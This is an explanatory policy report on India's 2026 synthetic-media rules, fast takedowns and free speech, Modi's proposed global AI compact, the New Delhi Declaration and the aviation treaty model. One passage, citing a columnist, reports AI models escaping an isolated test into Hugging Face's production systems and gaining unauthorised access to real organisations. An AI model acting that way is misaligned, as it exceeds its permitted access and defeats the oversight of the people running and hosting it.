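Users face penalties under existing laws, including up to three years in prison for identity theft or cheating by impersonation. Platforms can suspend their accounts and, where the law allows, give their names to the victim. Nanda objects that no judge or official has to approve the disclosure. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a government summary, adds that disclosure must follow due process but does not describe the process.

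Companies had ten days to prepare before the rules took effect on 20 February. Six days later, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two references to criminal law. The original notification had cited India's code of criminal procedure but not the penal code, which defines the offences.

### One fake video's journey to an Indian phone

Suppose a fraudster abroad uses a foreign app to fake a video of a well-known Indian banker recommending a bogus investment. The video falls in the banned category because the banker never said any of it, and labelling it would not make it legal.

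India's rules should stop the video at the app, but the app's owner may have no office, staff or assets in India. If the owner follows another country's labelling law, the app will give the video a visible label, signed metadata and perhaps a watermark. The fraudster can remove the label and metadata by playing the video on one device, recording the screen with another and cropping the edges, though the watermark may survive.

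He then uploads the copy to Instagram and declares that it is not synthetic. Meta, which owns Instagram, must check his declaration. It finds no metadata, and it can look for the watermark only if the app's owner has shared a detector. India cannot order every foreign developer to share one.

A retired teacher in Nagpur receives the video from her cousin on WhatsApp. WhatsApp's servers cannot inspect it because messages are encrypted between phones, and the teacher has no practical way to check the file herself. By the time the police send Instagram a notice, the video may have reached thousands of family groups. Instagram must then remove it within three hours and block identical copies, but a version with a coloured border is no longer identical.

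Shared standards would help at several of these points. Developers could describe AI-made content in the same metadata fields and let outsiders check for their watermarks, and platforms could keep the record when they compress a file. The teacher's phone could then warn her no matter which country the app came from. This part of Modi's case for international standards is sound, because a label is useful only if the next company in the chain can read it.

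No labelling standard would stop a fraudster from running an open model at home and leaving its output unmarked. Standards would make content from honest sources easier to recognise, which might in time make people more suspicious of the rest, but they would not let anyone prove that an unmarked video is fake.

*India's PM Modi Calls for Global AI Standards to Safeguard Digital Trust* (2026), by the Ethiopian News Agency (ENA), reports that Modi urged other countries to adopt standards similar to India's, but the official text of his speech does not go that far. India's rules would also be an incomplete model, because another country could copy them word for word and still choose a metadata format that Indian platforms cannot read.

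### How the European Union and China label AI content

The EU and China, like India, require both a signal for people and a signal for machines, but they differ over who must act and how much they specify:

| | India | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | 2026 amendment to the IT rules | Article 50 of the AI Act | Labelling measures in force since September 2025 |
| AI-written text | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
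| Hidden signal | Metadata or another provenance mechanism, where feasible | Any effective and interoperable machine-readable mark, where feasible | Metadata with contents set by a mandatory national standard |
| Platforms | Must ask uploaders and check their answers | No general duty to check uploads under Article 50 | Must check files for metadata and other signs of AI |
| Main sanction | Loss of legal immunity | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Penalties under existing internet and data laws |

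European law requires the developer of an AI system to add the machine-readable mark, and the person or business using the system to disclose deepfakes. The user must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For evidently artistic or satirical work, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. India's rules have no such provision, even though a convincing parody of a politician realistically depicts something that never happened.

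The AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on the market more time to mark their output. A voluntary code of practice suggests watermarks, metadata and other provenance signals as ways to comply.

China's rules are the most specific. Its national standard sets the minimum size of a visible label and the information that the metadata must contain, including a code for the company that made the content. Platforms mark a file as AI-made if its metadata confirms this, as possibly AI-made if only the uploader says so, and as suspected AI-made if the platform finds signs of AI. These grades present uncertain evidence more honestly than a single label would. A user may ask a Chinese AI company for a copy without the visible label, but the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

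The police could use the same record to trace a fraudster or a dissident. A global standard that required every file to identify who made it would carry this risk everywhere. Identifying the tool instead, as India's identifier does, is safer, although the tool's owner can often match a file to an account.

A developer selling in all three markets could probably meet every requirement by adding the strictest version of each signal. Small developers would find this harder, and many of them are the Indian startups that Modi hopes will "Deliver to the World".

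### Children

For children, Modi asked for more than protection from fake pictures. In the inaugural speech, he compared AI with a school syllabus, which adults choose with care, and said that it too must be "child-safe and family-guided", according to PMIndia. Because a syllabus sets what children learn, the comparison suggests controlling the content AI gives children as well as how people use it.

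The 2026 rules require AI tools and platforms to use technical measures to prevent synthetic child sexual abuse material. Users who publish it face up to five years in prison, or seven for a repeat offence. Platforms must also report offences to the authorities where the law requires it. The two-hour deadline for sexual images helps older children whose classmates have used an app to turn their photograph into a fake nude, but only if someone finds the image and complains.

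Little else in the rules would make AI "family-guided". They do not require chatbots to check a user's age, offer parental controls or respond safely to a child who talks about self-harm. Because the definition of synthetic content excludes text, a teenager's written conversation with an AI companion does not need a label. *Good-faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (Gupta, 2026) explains that educational material with illustrative content is also exempt. That exemption is sensible for a diagram of the heart, but it leaves schools and parents to check the accuracy of AI lessons.

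The Digital Personal Data Protection Act comes closer to Modi's phrase. From May 2027, companies will generally need verifiable parental consent to process the data of anyone under 18, and they may not track children or target advertising at them. This gives families some say over whether a child uses a service, but no control of the content it provides.

### Fast removal and free speech

The government's case for short deadlines is strongest for intimate images. A woman whose face has been put on a pornographic video suffers more harm every hour it circulates, and the platform needs little context to see that the video should come down. In the ANI interview, Modi mentioned deepfakes that target women, as well as dangers to children and the elderly. According to Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026), officials say that 36 hours was too slow once a post had gone viral.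 IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that on 6 August Prasada, the junior IT minister, defended the shorter deadlines in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, as part of the government's response to deepfakes.

This argument supports the two-hour rule for complaints about sexual images much better than the three-hour rule for official notices. According to DW, officials can demand removal of anything they consider illegal under any Indian law, including laws on public order. A false claim that a dam has burst may justify removal within three hours, but a disputed news report seldom does. Three hours also leave little time for a lawyer to read an order, let alone challenge it.

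India has a slower procedure with more protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld the government's power to block content under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act because the grounds were narrow and officials had to give written reasons and hear the people affected. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, argues that the government has since built a parallel system without those safeguards. Its main channel is Sahyog, a portal through which central and state agencies send notices to platforms. The agencies sent about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, nearly 2,000 a day, and state authorities accounted for 82 percent of them.

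The Internet Freedom Foundation says the portal lacks "hearings, independent committee review, or public disclosure", according to Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026). Officials must give reasons in their notices, and police officers must hold the rank of deputy inspector general or above to send them, but the person who wrote the post does not get a hearing before it is taken down.

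Automation then multiplies the effect of each decision. Large platforms once had only to "endeavour" to use automated tools, but since February they have had to use them to find and block content "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under an official notice. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The company attributes the rise to automatic detection of identical copies rather than to more government orders. Even if that is right, there could still be a serious problem, because one mistaken order can now remove thousands of posts. The figures do not show how many of the items were deepfakes, so they are not evidence that the policy has worked against deepfakes.

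Some of the removals look plainly wrong. Sinha reports that between 29 September and 23 November Meta blocked posts by the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, including birthday greetings and wedding invitations. The party says the posts' only common feature was the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition. Instagram also restricted the account of the cartoonist Satish Acharya for several weeks. If Meta was blocking only exact copies of content that an official had ordered removed, it is hard to see why it blocked so many different greetings. Meta says it is still refining the system. A technical fault or political bias would explain the pattern equally well, and the people affected cannot tell which it was.

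Several cases were before the courts in early December 2026:

- **Delhi, LiveLaw.** Instagram restricted two reels in which the legal news site reported on Supreme Court proceedings. The Delhi High Court issued notice on 19 November on its petition to restore them, according to LiveLaw (2026). The site also argues that the automated blocking rule is unconstitutional.
- **Delhi, the Youth Congress.** Manu Jain, the organisation's social media head, sued Meta and two ministries on 25 November and asked the court to strike down the same rule. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January.
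- **Bombay.** The comedian Kunal Kamra is challenging Sahyog and an amendment on content blocking. Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*, reports that Kamra complained in July that the government had still not replied.
- **Gujarat.** In a case about deepfakes, the social media company X asked the High Court in August to modify an instruction to join Sahyog, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

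Meanwhile, the government warned Meta in August to curb AI-generated content or face enforcement (McConvey, 2026, *India warns Meta to curb AI-generated content or face enforcement*). Meta is therefore under pressure from the government for leaving too much online and from the opposition for taking too much down.

The courts could strike down the automated blocking rule and keep the labels, the metadata and the two-hour deadline for intimate images, since none of these depends on it. Parliament could keep rapid removal for fraud and sexual abuse but return political speech to the slower procedure that the Supreme Court approved in 2015. That would protect most of the people the government cites to defend its rules, and make it harder for officials to silence its critics.

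## The proposed global compact and what governments have agreed

India can enforce its labelling rules only inside India, so Modi's plans for deepfakes depend partly on other governments accepting similar duties. The global compact he called for in February 2026 would require effective human oversight, safety-by-design and transparency, and would ban the use of AI for deepfakes, crime or terrorism. Four days later, governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which contains none of these duties and does not mention a compact. By early December, India had apparently not tabled a draft of the compact anywhere, and its ministers had begun to talk more about who should write AI rules and who should have access to the technology than about what the rules should contain.

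### A compact need not be a treaty

Modi did not call his proposed compact a treaty in his ANI interview, according to the transcript published by PMIndia, but the name alone would not determine whether it was legally binding. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, any written agreement between states that is governed by international law is a treaty, whatever its title, so governments could make the compact binding if they wanted to.

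Diplomats have mostly used the word "compact" for texts that are not legally binding. The Global Compact for Migration of 2018 describes itself as non-legally binding, and the UN Global Compact is a voluntary programme for companies. In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI among other subjects and creates no legal duties. People at the UN who heard Modi's phrase would probably have expected another non-binding text.

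A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Ratification normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate in the United States, and in India it may require Parliament to change the law. Once the treaty is in force, if a government breaks it, the other parties can demand that it stop and, if the treaty allows, take it to a tribunal. A government that ignores a declaration risks only embarrassment. But a declaration is much quicker to agree. A treaty on AI could take years to negotiate, and the technology it covers might be obsolete by then.

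A binding agreement is not necessarily useful either. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, but it lets each government choose how to deal with private companies. The C2PA format for provenance metadata is not binding, but anyone with the right software can check whether a file follows it. To do what Modi wants, the compact would need to be both binding and precise enough for compliance to be checked.

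### What each element would have to say

Modi's four elements are nouns without a subject. He did not say who should oversee the machines, or to whom companies should be transparent. Because treaties bind states, each duty would have to begin with a government's promise to impose it on companies and public bodies through national law. The wording below is one illustration of how a drafter might go about it:

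| Element | A duty that someone could check | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective human oversight | No public body may withdraw a benefit on an AI system's recommendation until a named official has examined the evidence and recorded a reason | Read a random sample of the recorded reasons and test whether officials catch errors |
| Safety-by-design | Developers of models above an agreed level of capability must run agreed tests before release and withhold any model that fails | Repeat the tests on the version that the public uses |
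| Transparency | Developers must publish their test results and report serious incidents to a national authority within a fixed number of days | Compare the reports with incidents known from courts, hospitals and the press |
| Strict prohibitions | Each state must make it an offence to use AI to depict a real person in a way likely to deceive, and must punish a list of other offences | Read each country's criminal law and count its prosecutions |

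Human oversight would be the easiest duty to write down and also the easiest to fake. An inspector who learns that officials approved 9,950 of 10,000 recommendations cannot tell whether the software is excellent or the officials have stopped reading. A better test would insert 100 recommendations known to be wrong, count how many the officials reject, and cancel the rest before they harm anyone. If the officials reject only 20, their oversight is ineffective, however good the written procedure. This duty would fall on governments as well as companies, and India has not yet accepted anything like it for its own welfare departments.

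Safety-by-design is harder to check because design happens inside a company, and outsiders usually see only the product. At the G7 summit in June, Modi said the idea means developers should not treat safety as an afterthought or an extra feature, according to PMIndia. A drafter would have to specify what evidence shows this, such as a dated hazard analysis or tests at fixed points during training. The tests would go out of date. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that discussions in New Delhi exposed how hard it is to test new capabilities when models outgrow existing benchmarks. Checking reliability on known capabilities seemed an easier place to start. The compact would therefore need a technical annex that experts could revise without reopening the whole agreement, as the aviation and shipping treaties have.

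Governments could build transparency rules on existing work. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow it. According to Brookings, a second version is under way. A compact could make these reports compulsory and give somebody the power to check them. India's promise to Britain about source code would not prevent this, since most of what the public needs to know is about how a model behaves, not its code.

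The prohibitions sound firmest and would probably cause the most trouble. India's own rules allow realistic synthetic video if it is labelled and does not deceive, so a flat ban on deepfakes would go further than Indian law. A ban on using AI for "crime" is circular, because crime is already illegal, and countries disagree about what it includes. Some, for example, criminalize criticism of the ruler. Governments would have to agree on a list of offences, as the parties to existing cybercrime treaties have done. They have failed to reach such agreement on terrorism before. After India proposed a comprehensive UN convention against it in 1996, negotiators argued for decades over whom it should cover.

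In the same interview answer, Modi praised India's approach to AI for its "focus on local risks and societal realities". A government can care about local harms and still want global rules, but a global prohibition requires countries to agree on what counts as harm.

### Three years of similar requests

By the February 2026 summit, Modi had been asking for something like the compact since August 2023. In a speech in New Delhi that month to the B20, the business forum of the G20 group of large economies, he called for a global framework for cryptocurrencies and said that AI needed a similar approach.

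In December 2023, Modi gave a speech to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that promotes responsible AI, that was more specific than his 2026 interview. He asked for a global framework on ethical use that would include a protocol for testing and deploying high-risk and frontier systems. He also suggested a watermark for AI-made content and an audit scheme that would grade AI tools red, yellow or green.

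At the Paris summit in February 2025, Modi called for a collective effort on governance and standards to address risks and build trust. He first used the phrase "global compact on AI" at the G20 in Johannesburg that November, with the same four elements in almost the same words. He also said there that AI systems affecting human life, security or public trust should be open to audit, a point he left out of the interview. The United States, which had the most to lose from a compact, boycotted the Johannesburg summit.

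Modi told ANI that India's part in the 2023 GPAI declaration and the Paris discussions showed its consistency, and India had been consistent on the general idea. His comparison with aviation and shipping seems to be new in 2026. It suggested a model for the compact, although he did not say which features of that model he wanted. Modi was also now hosting a summit whose closing statement could have included the compact.

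### The Declaration, item by item

The full text of the New Delhi Declaration, as published by the Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is less than a thousand words long apart from the list of endorsers. It has seven themes, from skills to energy efficiency. The table compares it with what Modi asked for in the interview and in his two addresses on 19 February:

| Modi's request | Closest passage in the Declaration |
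|---|---|
| Effective human oversight | None |
| Safety-by-design | A statement that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is foundational; recognition of "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Transparency | None, though a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons" would share tools and benchmarks that could help testers |
| Bans on AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism | None |
| Common principles and standards | Voluntary principles on reskilling and on efficient AI; no standards |
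| Authenticity labels and watermarks | None, unless "technical solutions" includes them |
| AI that is safe for children | None |
| Rights over data and a trusted global data framework | Respect for national sovereignty and national laws; nothing about data |
| AI as a multiplier and not a monopoly | A voluntary charter on access to AI resources; support for open-source applications "where appropriate" |

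Only the last request got a substantial answer. The word "voluntary" appears ten times and "non-binding" three times. The terms "watermark", "deepfake", "children", "standards", "human oversight", "risk", "safety", "transparency" and "data" do not appear.

The verbs are also cautious. Six times, the participants "take note of" an initiative or document, including the charter on access. In the UN General Assembly, that phrase means neither approval nor disapproval, and diplomats at other meetings generally choose it for the same reason. The closest the participants come to a promise is that they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI can serve humanity, which is too vague for anyone to show that a government had broken it.

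Other governments are unlikely to have deleted the compact at the last minute, because it was already absent from a revised draft of the declaration dated 10 February, a week before Modi called for it in the interview. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces this draft from his own government's summit, which is almost identical to the final text apart from small corrections of spelling and grammar.

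India may have proposed the four elements in an earlier version and met resistance, or it may have left them out from the start to attract more endorsements. The day before the Declaration came out, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that India was trying to "maximize the number" of countries, which he hoped would exceed 80, according to Common Dreams. His remark fits the second explanation somewhat better, because a text that banned anything would have made it harder to get that many endorsements.

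### Eighty-eight endorsers, then ninety-two

The first count of 88 endorsers covered 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, bringing the total to 91. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances small farmers. Reported totals therefore differ mostly because they date from different days, though some reports call all the endorsers "countries".

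The breadth of the list is a diplomatic success. It includes every member of the G7 and China, whose delegation was hardly visible at the summit. Iran and Israel both endorsed the text, as did Russia and Ukraine. It helped that the text required nothing of them, though governments at war with each other can sometimes agree on important rules.

Some absences are surprising for a summit that India held on behalf of the Global South. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, is not on the list. Neither are Malaysia, Pakistan or South Africa, which hosted the G20 meeting where Modi proposed the compact. These governments did not necessarily object, since some may not have got round to joining. Still, India's claim to speak for poorer countries would be stronger if Nigeria and South Africa were on the list.

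### Why the United States says no

The United States rejects global AI governance itself, not just the wording of any draft, and Kratsios (2026) gave the reasons in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said AI governance must fit the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local", and he favoured updating existing laws for each sector and use. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and he complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintains "a general atmosphere of fear". He did not want AI's promise to go unrealised for decades, as nuclear power's did.

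These arguments are strongest against a global body that would license AI models. A small company in Nairobi could hardly afford to apply to an agency in Geneva before each release. The arguments are much weaker against common tests or a shared watermark format, which could save that company money by letting it comply only once. The comparison with nuclear power can also support regulation, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did a great deal to turn the public against reactors.

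Kratsios objected to "imposing global standards" but announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, led by industry, to develop open, secure standards for AI agents. Modi's request for common standards could fit this approach if companies wrote the standards and governments chose whether to adopt them, but his strict prohibitions could not, because only governments can impose them.

Kratsios spent much of the rest of the speech offering to sell American technology. He defined AI sovereignty as owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's people, and called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic. He promised to include other countries' leading AI companies in American exports, to offer finance through several government agencies, and to send technical volunteers through a new branch of the Peace Corps. For a developing country, this was more concrete than Modi's compact,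 though it would leave the buyer dependent on American suppliers.

Kratsios also advised governments against "purely symbolic" international efforts. The day after he spoke, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although Common Dreams had reported that it apparently would not. Brookings considers the endorsement noteworthy because the United States had not joined the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. It suggests that the endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, and notes that Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks necessary.

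In the speech, however, that remark is about winning the American public's trust through a national policy that the administration wants Congress to pass, not about international rules. The endorsement is also weak evidence, because the United States was already doing everything the text called for. The safest conclusion is that Washington will sign a declaration on AI if it is friendly to business and explicitly non-binding. India now knows what such a text looks like, but it falls far short of the proposed compact.

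### What a voluntary text is worth

Amnesty International said the summit secured no concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices" by governments and technology companies, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. Amnesty cited predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, and argued that voluntary pledges and industry standards cannot replace rules that can prevent violations and give victims a remedy. The Internet Freedom Foundation said the summit promised "little more than spectacle".

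A coalition of digital rights groups said that the summit had failed to take up grassroots recommendations for transparency obligations and independent oversight, JURIST reports. The complaint is awkward for Modi because he was asking for similar things the same week. Transparency and oversight are half of his proposed compact, but the Declaration his government negotiated includes neither.

The organisers could reply that a modest text with American and Chinese support may do more good than an ambitious one without it. Voluntary texts sometimes lead to binding ones. The UN adopted its Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and opened two binding covenants based on it for signature in 1966. But the drafters of those covenants had a list of specific rights to work from. The New Delhi Declaration contains only voluntary projects and shared aspirations, so anyone trying to turn it into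 a treaty would have to invent the duties.

Those projects could still be useful. The Trusted AI Commons is supposed to collect tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. A safety institute in Kenya or Nepal might save months of work by adapting one of its tests. The value of the Commons will depend on who maintains it and whether anyone uses it. The same is true of India's dataset platform.

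### Evian: fewer bans, more testing

In June 2026, Modi attended the G7 summit in Evian at France's invitation and spoke in a session on the safe and rapid rollout of AI. He did not use the word "compact". The first of his four suggestions was safety-by-design, according to PMIndia. He mentioned human control only when discussing a message from the Pope, which he said expressed the same belief as MANAV, and he did not mention transparency.

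Modi also changed his approach to deepfakes. In February he wanted strict prohibitions, but in Evian he asked for global cooperation against deepfakes, misinformation and cyber fraud, and for governments to encourage watermarking and content authentication. This is a much weaker request than a ban but more realistic, because anonymous fraudsters are harder to reach with a prohibition than with a watermark detector. His proposal for common testing frameworks and regulatory sandboxes was the most practical version yet of the idea he had taken from aviation and shipping, and it revived the testing protocol he had suggested in 2023.

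In a new request, Modi said that democratic nations should be able to use the most advanced models to protect critical systems, such as power grids and banks, from cyberattack. India had good reason to ask, as the United States had begun to restrict foreign nationals' use of some of these models. But the request fits badly with a global compact. In the same passage, Modi argued that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all countries are. If that is true, hospitals in undemocratic countries need protection too. An arrangement for democracies alone would also exclude China, whose consent any global compact would need.

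### Geneva: principles without a proposal

On 7 July the junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, spoke for India at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The forum was an obvious place to propose another compact, because the General Assembly had created it to follow up the Global Digital Compact and it is open to all member states. According to Common Dreams, a UN scientific panel on AI was already calling for a global governance framework with shared standards and monitoring.

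Singh supported preserving human oversight, upholding human rights and preventing misuse. Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that he said the New Delhi summit reflected these principles. Some of the speeches reflected them, including Modi's, but the Declaration, which 90 countries endorsed, does not mention human oversight, human rights or misuse.

Singh also said that countries of the Global South must close their gaps in capacity before they can participate meaningfully in AI governance. He had a point, because a government without engineers cannot check a developer's test results or argue about the details of a standard. But waiting for every country to catch up would delay the rules for a very long time. It would make more sense to build the capacity and write the rules at the same time, with richer countries paying to train inspectors as part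 of the agreement.

He called the Dialogue a "deciding forum" and urged governments to choose consensus over conflict. Prokerala's report of his speech contains no draft text or request to negotiate one.

### BRICS: who writes the rules

India chaired BRICS in 2026, which gave it more influence over the group's agenda than it had over those in Evian or Geneva. BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has since admitted several other countries. In July 2025 its leaders had already declared that global governance of AI should reduce risks and meet the needs of all countries, but that it "must operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter". If global AI rules operate under national ones, each government can adjust them to suit itself, whereas in aviation countries generally build their national rules on an international minimum.

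BRICS foreign ministers discussed AI again in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that they stressed AI's economic opportunities and the need for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible.

BRICS leaders met in New Delhi in September and adopted a second "New Delhi Declaration", which is easy to confuse with the one from February. Its 140 points cover subjects ranging from Gaza to carbon tariffs. It also endorses India-led initiatives on financial risk, AI and big-cat conservation, according to Outlook India's *New Delhi Declaration Adopted At BRICS Summit 2026* (2026). 朱's (2026) summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, mentions AI once, as an immense opportunity for growth and development.

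Modi's main theme at this summit was representation. He wanted the Global South to become a "rule shaper" instead of a "rule follower" and called for equal participation in setting international rules for AI, cyberspace, outer space and biotechnology. The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reports that he also proposed a ten-point roadmap for reforming global governance, which members should finalise before the next summit. A fair share in drafting matters because countries that join after the text is finished rarely change it. But it is more useful to a government that has brought a proposal, and India had not shown what AI rules it would write.

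In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the columnist Mithun MK (2026) argues that the leaders wasted an opportunity. He says their declaration called for access, safety, security and cooperation and recognised that AI carries risks, but did nothing to restrain development of the most powerful systems. He contrasts this with warnings from the industry. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up.

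Mithun MK wants India to propose a temporary pause that others can verify. Companies would give independent evaluators access to their training systems and incident reports, and governments would agree on capability levels that trigger more tests or a halt. His article is an opinion piece, but its demands are easier to check than Modi's, because whether an evaluator has access to a training system is a yes-or-no question. Getting the United States to agree would be far harder. India would also lose little from a pause, since no Indian company was close to the frontier, and American and Chinese negotiators would surely point this out.

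### The General Assembly: a right to one's own models

Two weeks later, on 26 September, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly that countries should be free to create AI models in line with their national priorities. He also warned that misuse of AI was worsening bias. Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) does not mention any call for a compact in his speech. A country can build its own models and still follow common safety rules, just as it can have its own airline and accept international inspection. But the right to build them is a claim to freedom from interference, whereas the compact would limit what governments and companies may do.

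Other countries came closer to Modi's earlier position. German foreign minister Johann Wadephul urged governments to agree on common safety requirements for the most capable models, saying that "whenever power becomes global, responsibility must become global, too". John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, argued that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. Singapore wanted safeguards that keep people in control. India seems to have had possible partners for a first draft.

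Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said that the Global South could not simply become "a destination for data centres" while others made the decisions about AI. This is the concern that India shares most strongly. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026), reported from New Delhi, says that members of BRICS parliaments again supported equitable access to AI for the Global South at a meeting on 27 October. Access had become the part of India's programme that everyone in these forums could support, and it was the only part that the February Declaration had covered properly.

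### No sign of a draft

India does not appear to have put a draft of the compact before the G7, the UN or BRICS by early December 2026. A draft may exist, since ministries sometimes circulate papers privately for months. If one does, Indian ministers have said little about it in speeches where they could have asked for support.

India could have started with a UN General Assembly resolution that defined the compact's four elements and asked the Global Dialogue to work on them. Any UN member can table a resolution, so lack of power is not a good explanation for why India didn't. Both big AI powers led resolutions in 2024, the United States in March on safe and trustworthy AI and China in July on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither is binding, but each gave other governments a text to amend and eventually adopt.

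India has also turned Modi's proposals into treaties before. It launched the International Solar Alliance with France in 2015, and the founding agreement took effect two years later. Modi launched the International Big Cat Alliance in 2023, and it became a treaty-based organisation in 2025. Both subjects are easier than AI, because few people oppose solar power or big cat conservation and neither treaty restricts a powerful industry. Still, they show that the Indian government can complete the process within a couple of years when it wants to.

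American opposition better explains why the compact has no text. A draft with strict prohibitions would have forced Washington to reject it publicly while India was seeking American chips, investment and access to advanced models. As long as there is no text, India can advocate the compact without quarrelling with Washington, but other governments have nothing to sign, and supporters such as Germany may write their own version first.

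India will have further chances. Modi's BRICS roadmap is due before the group's next summit, which China will host in 2027. The AI summit series moves to Geneva in 2027 and to the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to The National (2026). Switzerland and the Emirates both endorsed the February Declaration, so India would not be dealing with a host that had refused to cooperate with it on AI.

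## How aviation and shipping rules work, and what would carry over to AI

Since India has not published a draft of the compact, the best clue to its design is Modi's comparison of AI with aviation and shipping. In each industry, a UN agency sets minimum standards, each government applies them to its own aircraft or ships, and other governments can refuse entry to any that fall short. No world authority enforces the rules. This works well for aircraft and less well for ships. Much of it would suit AI too, but a file is far harder to keep out of a country than an aircraft.

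### How 24 governments can set a rule for 193

Aviation rules are based on the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), which governments signed in Chicago and which took effect in 1947. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. The treaty itself contains few technical rules, and the rest are in annexes, which ICAO can amend without a new round of ratification. ICAO manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects ranging from pilots' licences to accident investigations.

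A new ICAO standard usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption. A group of experts drafts it, a technical commission reviews it, and governments and industry comment, as Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes. The ICAO Council, made up of 36 member states, then votes on it. Article 90 of the convention requires a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes, for adoption. The standard normally takes effect within three months unless a majority of all ICAO member states, at least 97, register their disapproval, and a government that does not respond is treated as having accepted it.

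Any government can still decline to follow a standard under Article 38 if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule is necessary. It must notify ICAO, which must then tell the other governments. The common rules of flight apply without exceptions only over the high seas.

Governments mostly stay close to the standards because of Article 33. It obliges each member to recognise other members' certificates for aircraft and crews if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the international minimum. An aircraft that fails a standard must carry a list of its shortcomings with its airworthiness certificate, and it cannot fly abroad without permission from each country it enters. A government can set weaker rules at home, but other countries may then refuse to let its airlines in.

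The convention also has formal penalties. Members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling in a dispute between states, and a government in default loses its vote. Pressure from large markets has probably mattered more. In January 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded that India's regulator fell short of ICAO standards, partly because it had too few full-time inspectors. Indian airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones. India hired more inspectors, and the FAA restored the country's rating in April 2015.

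### What ICAO's auditors find

ICAO has audited governments since 1999, and it publishes the scores by country in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. The auditors do not certify airlines. They ask whether a state has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a way to make airlines fix problems. They used a list of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024, and they calculate a score from the answers:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

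In ICAO's safety audits, a country skips questions that don't apply to it, such as those about aircraft design if it builds no aircraft. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the average government satisfied the auditors on about 62 percent of the questions in 2014 and still only about 69 percent at the end of 2024, eighty years after the Chicago conference.

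Governments do better at passing aviation laws than at enforcing them, averaging 78 percent on legislation but 57 percent on resolving safety problems. In western and central Africa, the averages were 83 and 36 percent. Staffing is a large part of the problem. 45 percent of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified people, and industry pays better. An AI regulator would find it even harder to attract and keep staff, since leading AI companies pay their engineers far more than airlines do.

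Article 38 also works less well in practice than on paper. Only a little over 60 percent of audited states have an effective system for identifying where they depart from the standards and notifying ICAO. Governments that rely on certificates from the other states may not know how those states' rules differ from the standards.

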